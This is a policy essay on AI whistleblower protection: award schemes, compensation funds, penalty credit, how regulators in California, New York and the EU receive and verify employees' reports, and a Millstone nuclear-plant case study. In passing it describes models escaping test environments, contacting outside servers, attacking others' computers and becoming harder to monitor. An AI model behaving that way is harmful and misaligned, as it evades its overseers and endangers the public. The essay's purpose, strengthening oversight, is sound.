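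Dey and colleagues studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three appeals-court decisions made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country, for example by raising the damages or penalties that a whistleblower could share. Judges on these courts sit in randomly chosen panels, so the timing of the decisions had little to do with how much fraud there was locally. The researchers compared what happened in the affected districts before and after the decisions with what happened elsewhere.

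Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the potential awards rose. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the shares of cases that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If the extra cases had been mostly baseless, the department should have dropped them sooner and joined fewer of them. Longer investigations could just mean that the cases were confusing, but that doesn't explain the rise in settlements as easily.

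Dey and colleagues also found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had told their company before suing. This is some of the best evidence against the fear that awards discourage employees from reporting internally, but the data include only concerns that became lawsuits, not those that companies and employees settled between themselves. The finding fits the SEC's experience, where about three-quarters of award winners had first raised the matter internally.

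The result may not carry over to a regulator that takes tips through a website. A lawsuit under the False Claims Act usually requires a lawyer, who has little reason to take a hopeless case. A tip to the SEC only requires filling out a form, which helps to explain how two people could send 12,000 of them. Awards probably do increase the number of weak reports when reporting is this easy. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. But that rule applies to award claims, and the staff still have to read the tips.

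Weak tips waste time, but they undermine the law only if the regulator punishes companies because of them. Beri and Baker explain that a company has less reason to follow the rules if it expects a fine either way. A regulator that checks evidence properly can therefore tolerate many bad reports. For AI, checking evidence requires staff who can read a model's test logs, and a new regulator may have only a few.

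Dey and colleagues also compared the whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age and position, and found that the whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500, or 8.6%, lower in the long term. The expected award was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years. However, the researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so someone who lost a good job but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

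An AI engineer would need much more. Gitau and colleagues cite median pay of $557,000 for engineers at Anthropic. Losing 8.6% of that would mean losing about $48,000 a year, so $140,000 would cover the loss for about three years, or less if she also lost unvested shares.

### Why British regulators rejected awards

In July 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority advised Parliament not to introduce awards for financial whistleblowers. They had looked at the American programmes and found no evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. They expected awards to require a complicated and expensive system and to benefit only the few people whose information led to a large fine. They also feared that awards would weaken companies' internal channels, and that some people would make malicious reports or let wrongdoing grow before reporting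 it. In court, a defence lawyer could tell the jury that the main witness stood to receive a large award. The regulators decided instead to require firms to run internal channels and put a senior person in charge of them.

Some of this advice is out of date. Dey and colleagues provide evidence on the quality of cases and on internal reporting that didn't exist in 2014. The SEC discourages delay by paying less to people who wait to report. Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, an article on a site that campaigns for whistleblowers, points to a 2024 report in favour of awards by the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. British practice has also changed. The competition authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels, and in late 2025 the tax authority began to offer 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in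 large cases.

Other objections still hold. Few whistleblowers receive anything, and a programme costs money to run. Payment can also make a witness less credible, although this matters less if she has led investigators to documents that prove the case without her. In AI the evidence will often be logs, whose reliability doesn't depend on her motives. Delayed reporting may be a more serious problem in AI than in finance, because a model with a dangerous flaw could cause harm that no later penalty would repair, whereas another six months of fraud usually costs investors more money.

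### A hypothetical engineer's calculation

Suppose an AI regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any penalty it collects, with no minimum. The following numbers are invented to show how the programme might look to someone deciding whether to report.

The safety engineer knows about a breach that carries a $1 million penalty, so her award would be between $100,000 and $300,000. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator will prove the breach and collect the penalty, so the award is worth $20,000 to $60,000 to her on average. She also sees a 10% chance that reporting will cost her $2 million in equity, about what Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose when he left OpenAI. Her average loss would be $200,000, more than three times the $60,000 average value of the highest award.

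She breaks even when the two sides are equal:

share paid × chance of a penalty × penalty = chance of losing equity × equity

With an award of 20%, the left side is 0.2 × 0.2 × the penalty, and the right side is 0.1 × $2 million. The penalty would have to reach $5 million for the two sides to be equal. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Average loss from reporting | Penalty needed to break even |
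|---|---|---|
| As above, with a 20% award | $200,000 | $5 million |
| The award is 30% | $200,000 | $3.3 million |
| The chance of a penalty is 5% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| The chance of losing the equity is 25% | $500,000 | $12.5 million |
| The chance of losing the equity is 5% | $100,000 | $2.5 million |

Halving the risk of retaliation, or doubling the chance that the regulator acts on a good report, helps an employee as much as doubling the award. A legislature with little money for awards could therefore get some of the same effect from strong protection and competent investigators.

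The calculation leaves out some important factors. Most people would want better than even odds before risking $2 million, and the award might arrive years after the dismissal. But many people would report even at a loss because they think it is right. The break-even penalty measures how far money offsets the risk, and can't be used to predict who will report.

Copying the SEC's percentages into a law like SB 53 would achieve little. Since SB 53 limits each penalty to $1 million, an award for one penalty could not exceed $300,000. If the law also copied the SEC's threshold, a single penalty would never earn an award, because the sanctions must total *more* than $1 million.

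Beri and Baker recommend awards for AI whistleblowers at least as large as the SEC's, with higher percentages unless the penalties are large, because AI staff may give up lucrative careers and companies may gain a great deal from breaking the rules. They add that an award should always be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise an employee and a company could agree to break the law, pay the fine and split the profit. Auditors might deserve less, since finding problems is already their job. They warn that suddenly introducing very high penalties and awards could turn companies against other regulation, such as audits, so they suggest extending a programme gradually.

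### Where awards already fit

Percentage awards suit some parts of AI law better than others, and chip smuggling is a good candidate. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the civil penalty for an illegal export can reach twice the value of the shipment, so a single large case could produce a substantial award. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could bring such cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create such a programme and, as introduced, offer whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected. Because the programme is for export violations, it would help a shipping clerk who notices false paperwork but not an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe.

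The existing programmes also cover some conduct by AI developers. If a company misled its investors about the safety of a model, an employee could take the evidence to the SEC. If it lied about safety tests to win a federal contract, she might be able to sue under the False Claims Act, where damages are three times the government's loss. In both cases the award would be for exposing financial deception, so an engineer who reports an honest but reckless decision to skip a test would get nothing.

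### Fixed awards and compensation funds

Some of the most useful reports would never lead to a fine. An engineer might warn a regulator about a danger that no rule covers, or report a problem early enough for the company to fix it before breaking any rule. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a kind of system in which a developer would need official permission to train a very large model and again to release it. Under such a system, a report of falsified tests might lead the regulator to refuse permission, which could prevent a disaster but wouldn't produce any money to share with the employee who made the report.

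A regulator could offer a *fixed award* for such reports, for example $250,000 for information that leads it to order a test stopped or a serious flaw repaired. The employee would know the sum in advance, and it would not depend on a penalty. But it would be harder to decide who has earned it, because a fine is a public and fairly objective sign that a report was good. Without a fine, officials would have to judge how much a warning had helped. They might be too generous with dramatic stories, or so cautious that nobody expected to be paid. Written criteria and a short public account of each award, without the employee's name, would help.

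A fixed sum also can't suit everyone. The engineer's 20% chance of $250,000 is worth $50,000, still far below her average loss. Satisfying her would take an offer of $1 million, which might tempt junior staff to turn every disagreement into a safety report.

A *compensation fund* deals with her problem more directly. It would replace part of the salary and equity that someone lost after making a protected disclosure, but would pay nothing for the report itself. If it covered three-quarters of the lost equity, her average loss would fall from $200,000 to $50,000, and the penalty needed to break even would fall from $5 million to $1.25 million. The fund could pay her while her case against the company continued, and reclaim the money from the company if she won. Because nobody would get rich from it, it should also be less likely to crowd out moral motives or damage her credibility as a witness.

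The fund would need a way to value shares in private companies. It could use the price investors paid in the company's last share sale, then adjust the payment when the employee's colleagues could next sell their shares. It would also need money before the regulator had collected any penalties. The SEC's fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025, but that money came from years of enforcement against a very large industry. A small annual levy on large frontier developers could provide the AI fund's first money.

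Some employees would abuse the fund. For example, an employee who expected to lose her job could file a report in the hope that the fund would support her for the next year. Officials could require early evidence that the report contributed to her dismissal before paying, and limit the payments to a year or two unless a court agreed with her. Even with these limits, a fund looks like a better first step for AI than percentage awards, because it helps most where employees most fear losing equity and doesn't depend on large penalties. Percentage awards could follow if legislatures raised the penalties.

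### Reduced penalties for companies that disclose early

If a regulator punishes a company equally whether it reports a problem or hides it, the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody looks closely for problems. *Penalty credit* is a reduction in the penalty for a company that finds a breach itself, tells the regulator promptly and fixes it. This gives managers a financial reason to welcome an employee's internal report, since it may reduce what the company has to pay.

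The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency has given companies credit for reporting their own violations since the 1990s. A company that finds a violation through its own audits or compliance system, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the entire punitive part of the penalty. The agency may still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. It gives no credit for repeated violations, violations that caused serious harm, or violations that an employee has already reported to the authorities.

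That last condition rewards speed, but it can make a company see its employees as rivals. A company that has just begun a sincere investigation could lose its credit because the engineer, unaware of it, contacted the regulator the same day. The U.S. Justice Department's Criminal Division was more lenient when it launched its own awards in August 2024. A company that disclosed the matter within 120 days of receiving an internal report, cooperated and put things right could still qualify for a presumption against prosecution, even if the employee had gone to the department first. For a dangerous model, 120 days would be far too long, but a regulator could keep the grace period and shorten it to a few days for anything still running.

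Reducing penalties for companies that disclose breaches can also reduce employees' awards if the two rules are badly matched. Suppose a breach carries a penalty of $10 million, and an employee who reports it directly to the regulator would get 20%, or $2 million. If she tells her company first and it discloses the breach, the regulator might halve the penalty, and her award would fall to $1 million. The regulator can avoid this by basing her award on the penalty before the reduction. It should also treat the company's disclosure as hers if it resulted from her report, as the SEC does for people who come to it within the 120 days.

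A company's disclosure may be incomplete. Managers could describe a month of ignored warnings as a minor fault caught quickly, and still receive credit for disclosing it. To compare the company's account with the employee's, a regulator could ask for her original report with her identity removed, the logs, and a record of when each manager saw the report. It could also cancel the credit if the company later turned out to have punished her.

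Regulators shouldn't give credit for disclosures that the law already requires, such as reporting a critical safety incident within SB 53's 15-day deadline. Credit is better used for disclosures of near misses and of breaches of the company's own safety framework that nobody outside would have noticed.

Like awards, penalty credit is worth little when penalties are small. Even if California waived SB 53's maximum penalty, the company would save $1 million, or at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a large frontier developer. A company that feared bad publicity, a delayed launch or a private lawsuit more than the fine would still have reason to keep quiet. Regulators could offer something more valuable, such as fewer inspections for companies with a good record of disclosure, but only if they already carry out inspections.

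## Receiving reports at the regulator and acting on them

Some employees who would risk their jobs to report a danger keep quiet because they doubt that officials would understand it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of staff at frontier AI companies in which every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey came from AIWI, which Koch founded, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents, so there may have been very few. But the doubt is reasonable. Ganz and Koch, writing soon after SB 53 passed, thought California's government had barely any expertise in AI.

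If the safety engineer decides to tell a regulator that a model under test keeps connecting to an outside server, she needs a safe way to send the report. The regulator needs staff who can judge whether the report is serious, check it and act on it without revealing who sent it.

### Where an employee can send a report

The EU AI Office has the most complete system. It opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, according to Ancenys, a lawyer at A&O Shearman. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models may use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, so the contract tester could report too. The European Commission says people can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, even while they follow the case and answer officials'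 questions through a secure inbox.

The AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, to say within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its powers, and to give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Pingen notes that for the first eight months confidentiality was the main safeguard, because the EU directive did not yet automatically cover reports about the AI Act.

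Ganz and Koch suggest that American staff might take their concerns to European regulators if no American office has the expertise. This could be risky for an engineer in California, because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include foreign regulators.

California relies on an older hotline that its Attorney General runs for whistleblowers in all industries. SB 53 opens it to reports of catastrophic risk. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority. Officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential, but only during the initial review. This partly addresses the Institute for Law & AI's objection that the state's outside channels have no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality.

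SB 53 also sets no deadline for the Attorney General to reply to a report, so the state could leave one unanswered without breaking that law. By contrast, a large developer must send monthly updates to an employee who uses its internal channel.

New York's Attorney General has gone furthest in asking for reports. In September 2026, she appealed to any worker with relevant inside knowledge to use her office's anonymous portal. But under the state's whistleblower law, employees are normally expected to tell their employer first, so a worker who goes straight to the portal might have no protection if the company identifies them, unless an exception applies. The Attorney General's office could reduce this risk by explaining the exceptions next to the portal link.

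The office will also enforce the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act will require large developers to report incidents and publish their safety measures, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. IRMI notes that the act gives private individuals no right to sue, so only the state can enforce it. An employee who sees a breach will depend on the Attorney General to act on it.

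### The first reply

An automatic message with a case number can confirm at once that the engineer's report has arrived. A person then has to find out whether the report can wait. Fourteen working days, or nearly three weeks, is a long time to decide whether a report has gone to the right regulator if the model is still running. A regulator could ask on the form whether the danger is happening now, and keep someone on call to read any report where the answer is yes.

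The first reply is also the best time to ask about the risk to the engineer, including how many people know what she knows, whether she has already complained to her manager, and which details would identify her. If only three people watched the test, the office should know that before it contacts the company.

The regulator should also ask the employee what it may pass on. According to the European Commission, the AI Office refers complaints made through its separate complaints tool to a national authority only with the complainant's prior consent. SB 53, however, allows the Attorney General to send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies without asking the employee.

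### Sorting the reports

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Sorting is difficult even for a competent office, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose an office receives 200 reports in a year, of which 10 are serious. An official reads each one and decides whether to send it to a technical specialist. If the official sends on 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the other 190, the specialists receive 9 serious reports and 19 others. Only about 32% of the 28 reports they receive are serious.

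The check is fairly accurate, but two-thirds of the reports it flags are false alarms because weak reports are much more common than serious ones. The office therefore needs people who can read a model's test logs to review each flagged report before it starts formal proceedings against a company.

Suppose this second check takes a specialist five days per report. The office could reduce the work by making the first check stricter, but it would then miss more of the serious reports.

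| First check | Serious reports flagged | Other reports flagged | Serious reports missed | Specialist days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of serious reports, flags 10% of the rest | 9 | 19 | 1 | 140 |
| Strict: catches 70%, flags 2% of the rest | 7 | about 4 | 3 | about 55 |
| Lenient: catches all, flags 30% of the rest | 10 | 57 | 0 | 335 |

One person works perhaps 220 days a year, so the lenient check would need a second specialist, while the strict one would take only a quarter of one person's time. An office short of specialists will be tempted to use the strict check and may never find out that it discarded three serious reports.

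If all 28 reports arrived in the same week, perhaps after a well-publicised accident, a single specialist would need more than six months to get through them. The office should therefore start with the reports that describe the worst and most immediate harm, even if others are better documented.

AI systems could help the regulator read reports. But if the regulator used a commercial chatbot, it could send an employee's report to the company the report accuses, so it would need a model that runs on its own computers.

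Existing offices are small for their workload. The EU unit responsible for frontier models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began, and receiving reports is only one of their jobs (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders, which expects enforcement to depend on complaints until then (*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026, in Czech). If that is right, the unit will choose which companies to examine largely from employees' reports, and mistakes in sorting those reports will matter more.

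California's Attorney General's office said it was hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch. One expert could just about handle the 28 flagged reports but would have little time to help with lawsuits. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the study that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they receive.

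### Checking whether a report is true

A specialist can start by working out what the company's records would contain if the report were true. If the model reached an outside server, the connection should appear in the network logs, and there may be an automatic alert or a message from someone who noticed it. The engineer can tell the office where to find these records without copying them.

The office then has to get the records from the company. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. So its staff could repeat the test themselves. If they find a problem, they can require the company to fix it and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

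The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", its term for less formal discussions with the developer. These make sense when a rule is unclear or the company is honest. But when an employee has reported a cover-up, starting with a discussion gives managers time to alter or delete records. In such cases the office could order the company to preserve its logs before talking to it.

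California's Attorney General can issue investigative subpoenas, which are orders to hand over information. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, four months after the public attack. That is quick for a legal case, but too slow to help an engineer who wants a test stopped this week.

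### When a report describes a danger but no breach

The most worrying report an office receives may describe a catastrophic risk that involves no illegal conduct. The Institute for Law & AI warns that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. So although SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a lawful catastrophic risk, it doesn't make any official responsible for dealing with it.

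An office in this position still has several options, the simplest of which is to look again for a breach. The engineer may not know that her company's published safety framework promised to monitor every test, or that an executive publicly said the test environment was secure. A broken promise or false statement of this kind could violate SB 53, so an official who compares her report with the company's documents might find a case she missed.

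This is easier in Europe, because a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking its general duty to reduce systemic risks even if no specific rule covers the danger. But the duty doesn't apply to research before release, and developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The office can also ask the company about the danger. In November 2026 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Such a model may not break any rule, but having to explain the problem to a regulator gives the company a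 reason to work on it.

If the danger threatens someone in particular, the office can warn them. An official who found the engineer's report credible could have told the likely targets of an escaped model what kind of attack to expect, without saying where the information came from. A warning may prevent more harm than a fine, and it doesn't require proof that anyone broke the law.

A more forceful option is to sue under general law. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on *public nuisance*, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. The state accuses OpenAI of testing models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The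 case is too new to show whether courts will accept this use of the doctrine. It also followed a real attack, and a judge might be less willing to stop a test based on one employee's prediction that something will go wrong.

Finally, the office can pass the report to people who can change the law, as SB 53 allows. A legislature that hears about the same unregulated danger from several companies has good reason to write a rule, though this won't help with the test that is running now.

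### California's two offices

California sends companies' incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) and covered employees' reports to the Attorney General. Suppose a company tells the OES that a model escaped for ten minutes and did no harm, while an engineer tells the Attorney General that it escaped repeatedly over three weeks. Each report looks plausible alone, so an official would have to see both to notice the contradiction.

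The split also makes one of the most useful kinds of employee report harder to check. If the engineer says that her company never reported an incident, the Attorney General has to ask the OES whether it did. The Attorney General's staff would also want to compare what employees tell them with the summaries that large developers send the OES, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

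The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to "appropriate state agencies", but doesn't require either to do so. A written agreement between the two offices could fix much of this without a new statute. Under it, the OES would send the Attorney General a copy of every incident report, and the Attorney General would tell the OES about urgent dangers after removing the employee's name.

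An employee might try the OES's own portal, which accepts incident reports from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the portal as a place to submit reports of critical safety incidents and companies' risk summaries, and doesn't mention employees. The engineer's warning about an escape that has hurt nobody may not fit the form. SB 53 requires the OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public, so the office could lawfully leave her report unread.

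From January, New York will have a similar division between the Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General. In the EU, the AI Office receives both kinds of report, which is an advantage of its system.

### How acting on a report can expose its source

A regulator can keep an engineer's name secret and still reveal her identity by acting on her report. If inspectors arrive a week after she reports and ask for the logs of the test she watched, her managers can guess that she was the source.

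Economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a wrongdoer threatens to punish an employee for reporting, and can see whether the authority intervenes but not whether the employee reported. If the authority intervenes only after reports, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that someone reported, so the threat deters reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the authority also sometimes intervene when it has received no report.

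A numerical example shows how this protects the source. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee of any given company has reported it, and the regulator inspects every company that it receives a report about. If it inspects no others, an inspection reveals a report with certainty. Now suppose it also inspects 30% of the companies without a report. The chance that an inspected company is the subject of a report becomes:

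0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.10 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 27%

An inspected company would now be wrong nearly three times out of four if it assumed that someone had reported it. If three people could have reported it and are equally likely to have done so, the chance that the engineer did falls from 33% to 9%.

The protection is expensive because the regulator would have to carry out 37 inspections instead of 10 among 100 companies. It would also have to keep inspecting companies that no one has reported when money is short, even though a budget office will want to cut those inspections first. If the regulator stopped them and companies noticed, an inspection would again reveal that someone had made a report.

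There are only a few large AI developers, so a regulator may be able to afford to inspect all of them every year. If it received a report about one of them, it could look more closely at the reported matter during that company's inspection. The visit itself would not reveal that anyone had made a report, because the regulator would inspect every company whether or not it had received one.

Inspectors' requests can still expose the source. A request for the logs of one test on one afternoon points to the people who were there, so inspectors could instead ask for the logs of all cybersecurity tests in the past three months and find the right one themselves. They could also send the same questions to several companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August 2026, to more than one provider, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's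 first requests for information*. In California, the summaries that developers send to the OES would provide good cover, since officials can always ask follow-up questions about a document that the company itself submitted.

If a danger is urgent, such as a model attacking other people's computers, the office has to contact the company at once, even if the call exposes the engineer. The office should warn her first if it can, so that she has time to find a lawyer and save copies of her good performance reviews.

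The risk returns if the office brings a case, because the company has a right to see the evidence against it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft EU procedure would give developers access to the case file only through outside advisers. This would keep an employee's manager from reading her report, but the advisers work for the company and might need to ask its staff about the facts. It is safer for the office to treat the report as a lead and build the case on records obtained from the company, since it may then never need to use her report as evidence.

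### Handling secrets and dangerous details

An employee's report may contain trade secrets, details of an unfixed security flaw, or a model's answers about making a biological weapon. A leak from the regulator could cause the kind of harm the employee was trying to prevent. It would also give developers an argument against letting staff talk to officials.

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. It also requires the OES to restrict reports about the internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. It doesn't set this limit for employees' reports at the Attorney General's office, although those may be just as sensitive and may also contain somebody's name. The AI Office promises certified encryption and restricted internal access for its reporting tool.

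Collecting less information is also a good protection. On its form, the office could ask for a general description first and tell people not to upload model weights, working attack code or instructions for making weapons. If a specialist needs such material, the office can arrange a safer way to receive it or use its formal powers to examine it at the company. The office would keep any dangerous file on a computer without an internet connection and record everyone who opens the file.

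The office should also store the engineer's identity separately from her technical evidence, because a specialist can judge a log without knowing who sent it. This matters because regulators and AI developers recruit from the same small group of people. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined the OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the OES gains from them. But an official who checks a report about a company this year may work there next year, so the office needs rules on conflicts of interest and on what former staff may reveal.

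Too much secrecy can also do harm, because a flaw may go unfixed if the Attorney General's staff can't show it to the state's cybersecurity experts. The office can often send those experts only the technical description, without naming the employee or even the company.

### Feedback and published results

The engineer will want to know what happened to her report. The office may not be able to tell her much while it is investigating, and it can't share the secrets of other teams at her company. But it can tell her whether a specialist has read the report, whether the office needs more from her, and whether it has closed the case. If it closed the case because the connection was harmless, an explanation may reassure her. If it closed the case because it had no legal power to act, she needs to know so that she can try another authority.

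Other employees will judge the office by its published results, and so far there are almost none. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports its tool received in its first year or what came of them. As of early December 2026, New York's appeal was less than three months old. The OES's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists none yet. The Attorney General's first report on covered employees' disclosures is due the same day.

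It is also unclear whether an employee's report has yet led to action against an AI developer. An office that protects its sources would avoid saying so if one had.

California's summaries of the reports it receives will be anonymous and will combine information from different cases. SB 53 requires information only about reports that the offices have reviewed, so unread ones might not appear at all. The Attorney General could volunteer more, such as the number of reports received, the typical time before a person replied, and the number that led a company to change something. He would have to be careful about detail because there are so few developers. A sentence about "one report concerning a cybersecurity test" could let the engineer's manager recognise her.

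## Checking that a company's channel works

An AI developer's reporting channel may receive no reports in a year because nothing went wrong, because staff told their managers, who fixed the problems, or because staff were afraid. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (November 2025) noted no publicly known case of whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic since summer 2025. This is mildly reassuring, but a company where everyone was too frightened to speak could have the same record.

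A reporting channel can meet every legal requirement, including an anonymous hotline and punctual updates, and still be useless. To check whether it works, a regulator has to learn what happened to the people who used it and why others didn't.

### Five ways to check a channel

The easiest way for a regulator to check a channel is to read what the company tells its directors. A year of board reports should let the regulator follow a concern from when an employee raises it to when the company fixes the problem. A company can hide a warning about an insecure test environment by describing it as "a disagreement about test procedures", or by leaving it out because a manager settled it. The regulator should therefore ask for the full list of cases and compare it with the reports. Board minutes may also show whether the directors asked any questions.

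Inspectors can learn more about how well a company handles reports from its files on closed cases. The files show who handled a report, whether they looked at the logs, how long the employee waited for an answer and whether anyone checked the fix. Inspectors should choose the files themselves, because the company would offer its best ones. They should also ask for the record of edits, in case someone altered the files before the inspection. The files won't cover concerns that employees never raised.

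The regulator has to ask staff about those concerns, in confidential interviews or an anonymous survey. Asking whether they had a concern in the past year and what they did about it is better than asking whether they would report a safety problem, which invites a flattering answer. If 50 people had a concern and 20 of them told nobody, something is wrong. Managers can influence the answers by choosing who gets interviewed or hinting at the right thing to say. At an AI developer, staff who own shares may give favorable answers without any pressure from managers, because they know a bad result could delay a launch. Results for a team of three aren't anonymous, so an outside body should hold the answers and combine those from small teams before the company sees anything.

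A regulator could also send a test report, much as shops hire people to pose as customers. The message might describe an invented gap in a test environment. The regulator would see how quickly someone replied, whether their follow-up questions made sense, and whether the report reached the manager it complained about. One director should know about the test, so that nobody stops an expensive training run or investigates an innocent colleague because of it. If the tests all look alike, the company will learn to recognise them and handle them well. A test also can't show how the company treats a real employee whose manager is angry with her.

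The most thorough and expensive method is to appoint an independent monitor, an outside team that stays for months or years with access to staff and files. It can use all the other methods and also watch how managers behave between inspections. The company usually pays the monitor, so the monitor may soften its findings in the hope of more work.

### Millstone, 1996–1999

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, used most of these methods at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. By the end of March 1996 the owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had shut down all three reactors, two of them because of faults in safety equipment. The company already had a channel for safety concerns. Since 1991, its own studies had found that managers handled concerns badly and tended to punish the people who raised them, but little changed. Over ten years, the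 NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant.

On 24 October 1996 the NRC told the owner it could not restart any reactor until it had dealt with this. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) required the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent monitor. The NRC had to approve the monitor, which could not include anyone who had been involved in the work it would oversee. The monitor had free access to the site, surveyed staff, and reported at least quarterly to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit its findings first. If an employee brought the monitor a concern but didn't want to tell the company or the NRC, the monitor had to pass it to the NRC.

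The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed 239 workers in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every department. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) gives the results that NRC staff used to judge progress. Of the people the consultants contacted who had used the company's channel, 88% said they would use it again. The company had increased the channel's staff from three or four people to about 25.

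| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Of these, confirmed by April 1998 | 53 (55%) | 109 (55%) |
| Allegations sent to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Confirmed share of the allegations that the NRC had closed | 28% | 20% |

NRC staff thought the rise in the first row showed that employees were willing to go to the company, not that the plant had become twice as dangerous. The second row supports this view, because the extra concerns were as likely to be true as the earlier ones. The third row is less reassuring, since no other American nuclear site produced as many allegations in 1997. NRC staff attributed this partly to the company's campaign to get people to speak up. That explanation was convenient, but the rate did fall substantially in late 1998, according to *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy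 Company* (Travers, 1999).

NRC staff also read 18 of the company's case files and found the investigations fair and mostly prompt. In two cases, the staff also checked that the company had made the repair. Eighteen files is a small sample. If the company had mishandled one case in ten, a random sample of 18 would contain no mishandled cases about 15% of the time (0.9^18). A large AI developer with 40 reports a year would be easier to check because an inspector could read every file.

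At Millstone, the company kept a list of "focus areas", parts of the plant where staff might be afraid to raise concerns. The number fell from 33 to nine, but the company had meanwhile decided not to list an area if it caught the trouble early. Callan noted that the count might no longer be a useful measure.

The company also made new mistakes while the monitor was there. In the summer of 1997 it took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. In response, it had a board of senior managers review serious disciplinary action before it took effect. An AI developer could easily set up a similar board.

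The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in June 1998 and lifted the order in January 1999, although Travers still saw "some fragility" in the programme. Commissioner Merrifield based his vote partly on the company's plans for further independent audits (NRC, 1999). The NRC also kept inspecting, and its *Millstone Station Employee Concerns and Safety Conscious Work Environment Inspection* summarises a later visit that found staff were comfortable raising safety concerns.

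The monitor's contract barred it from working for the company for 12 months after the order ended, to remove the temptation to write favorable reports. The company then asked to keep using the consultants, and NRC staff didn't object. The staff had good reason, since local people trusted the consultants. But such a ban won't restrain future monitors much if they expect regulators to waive it.

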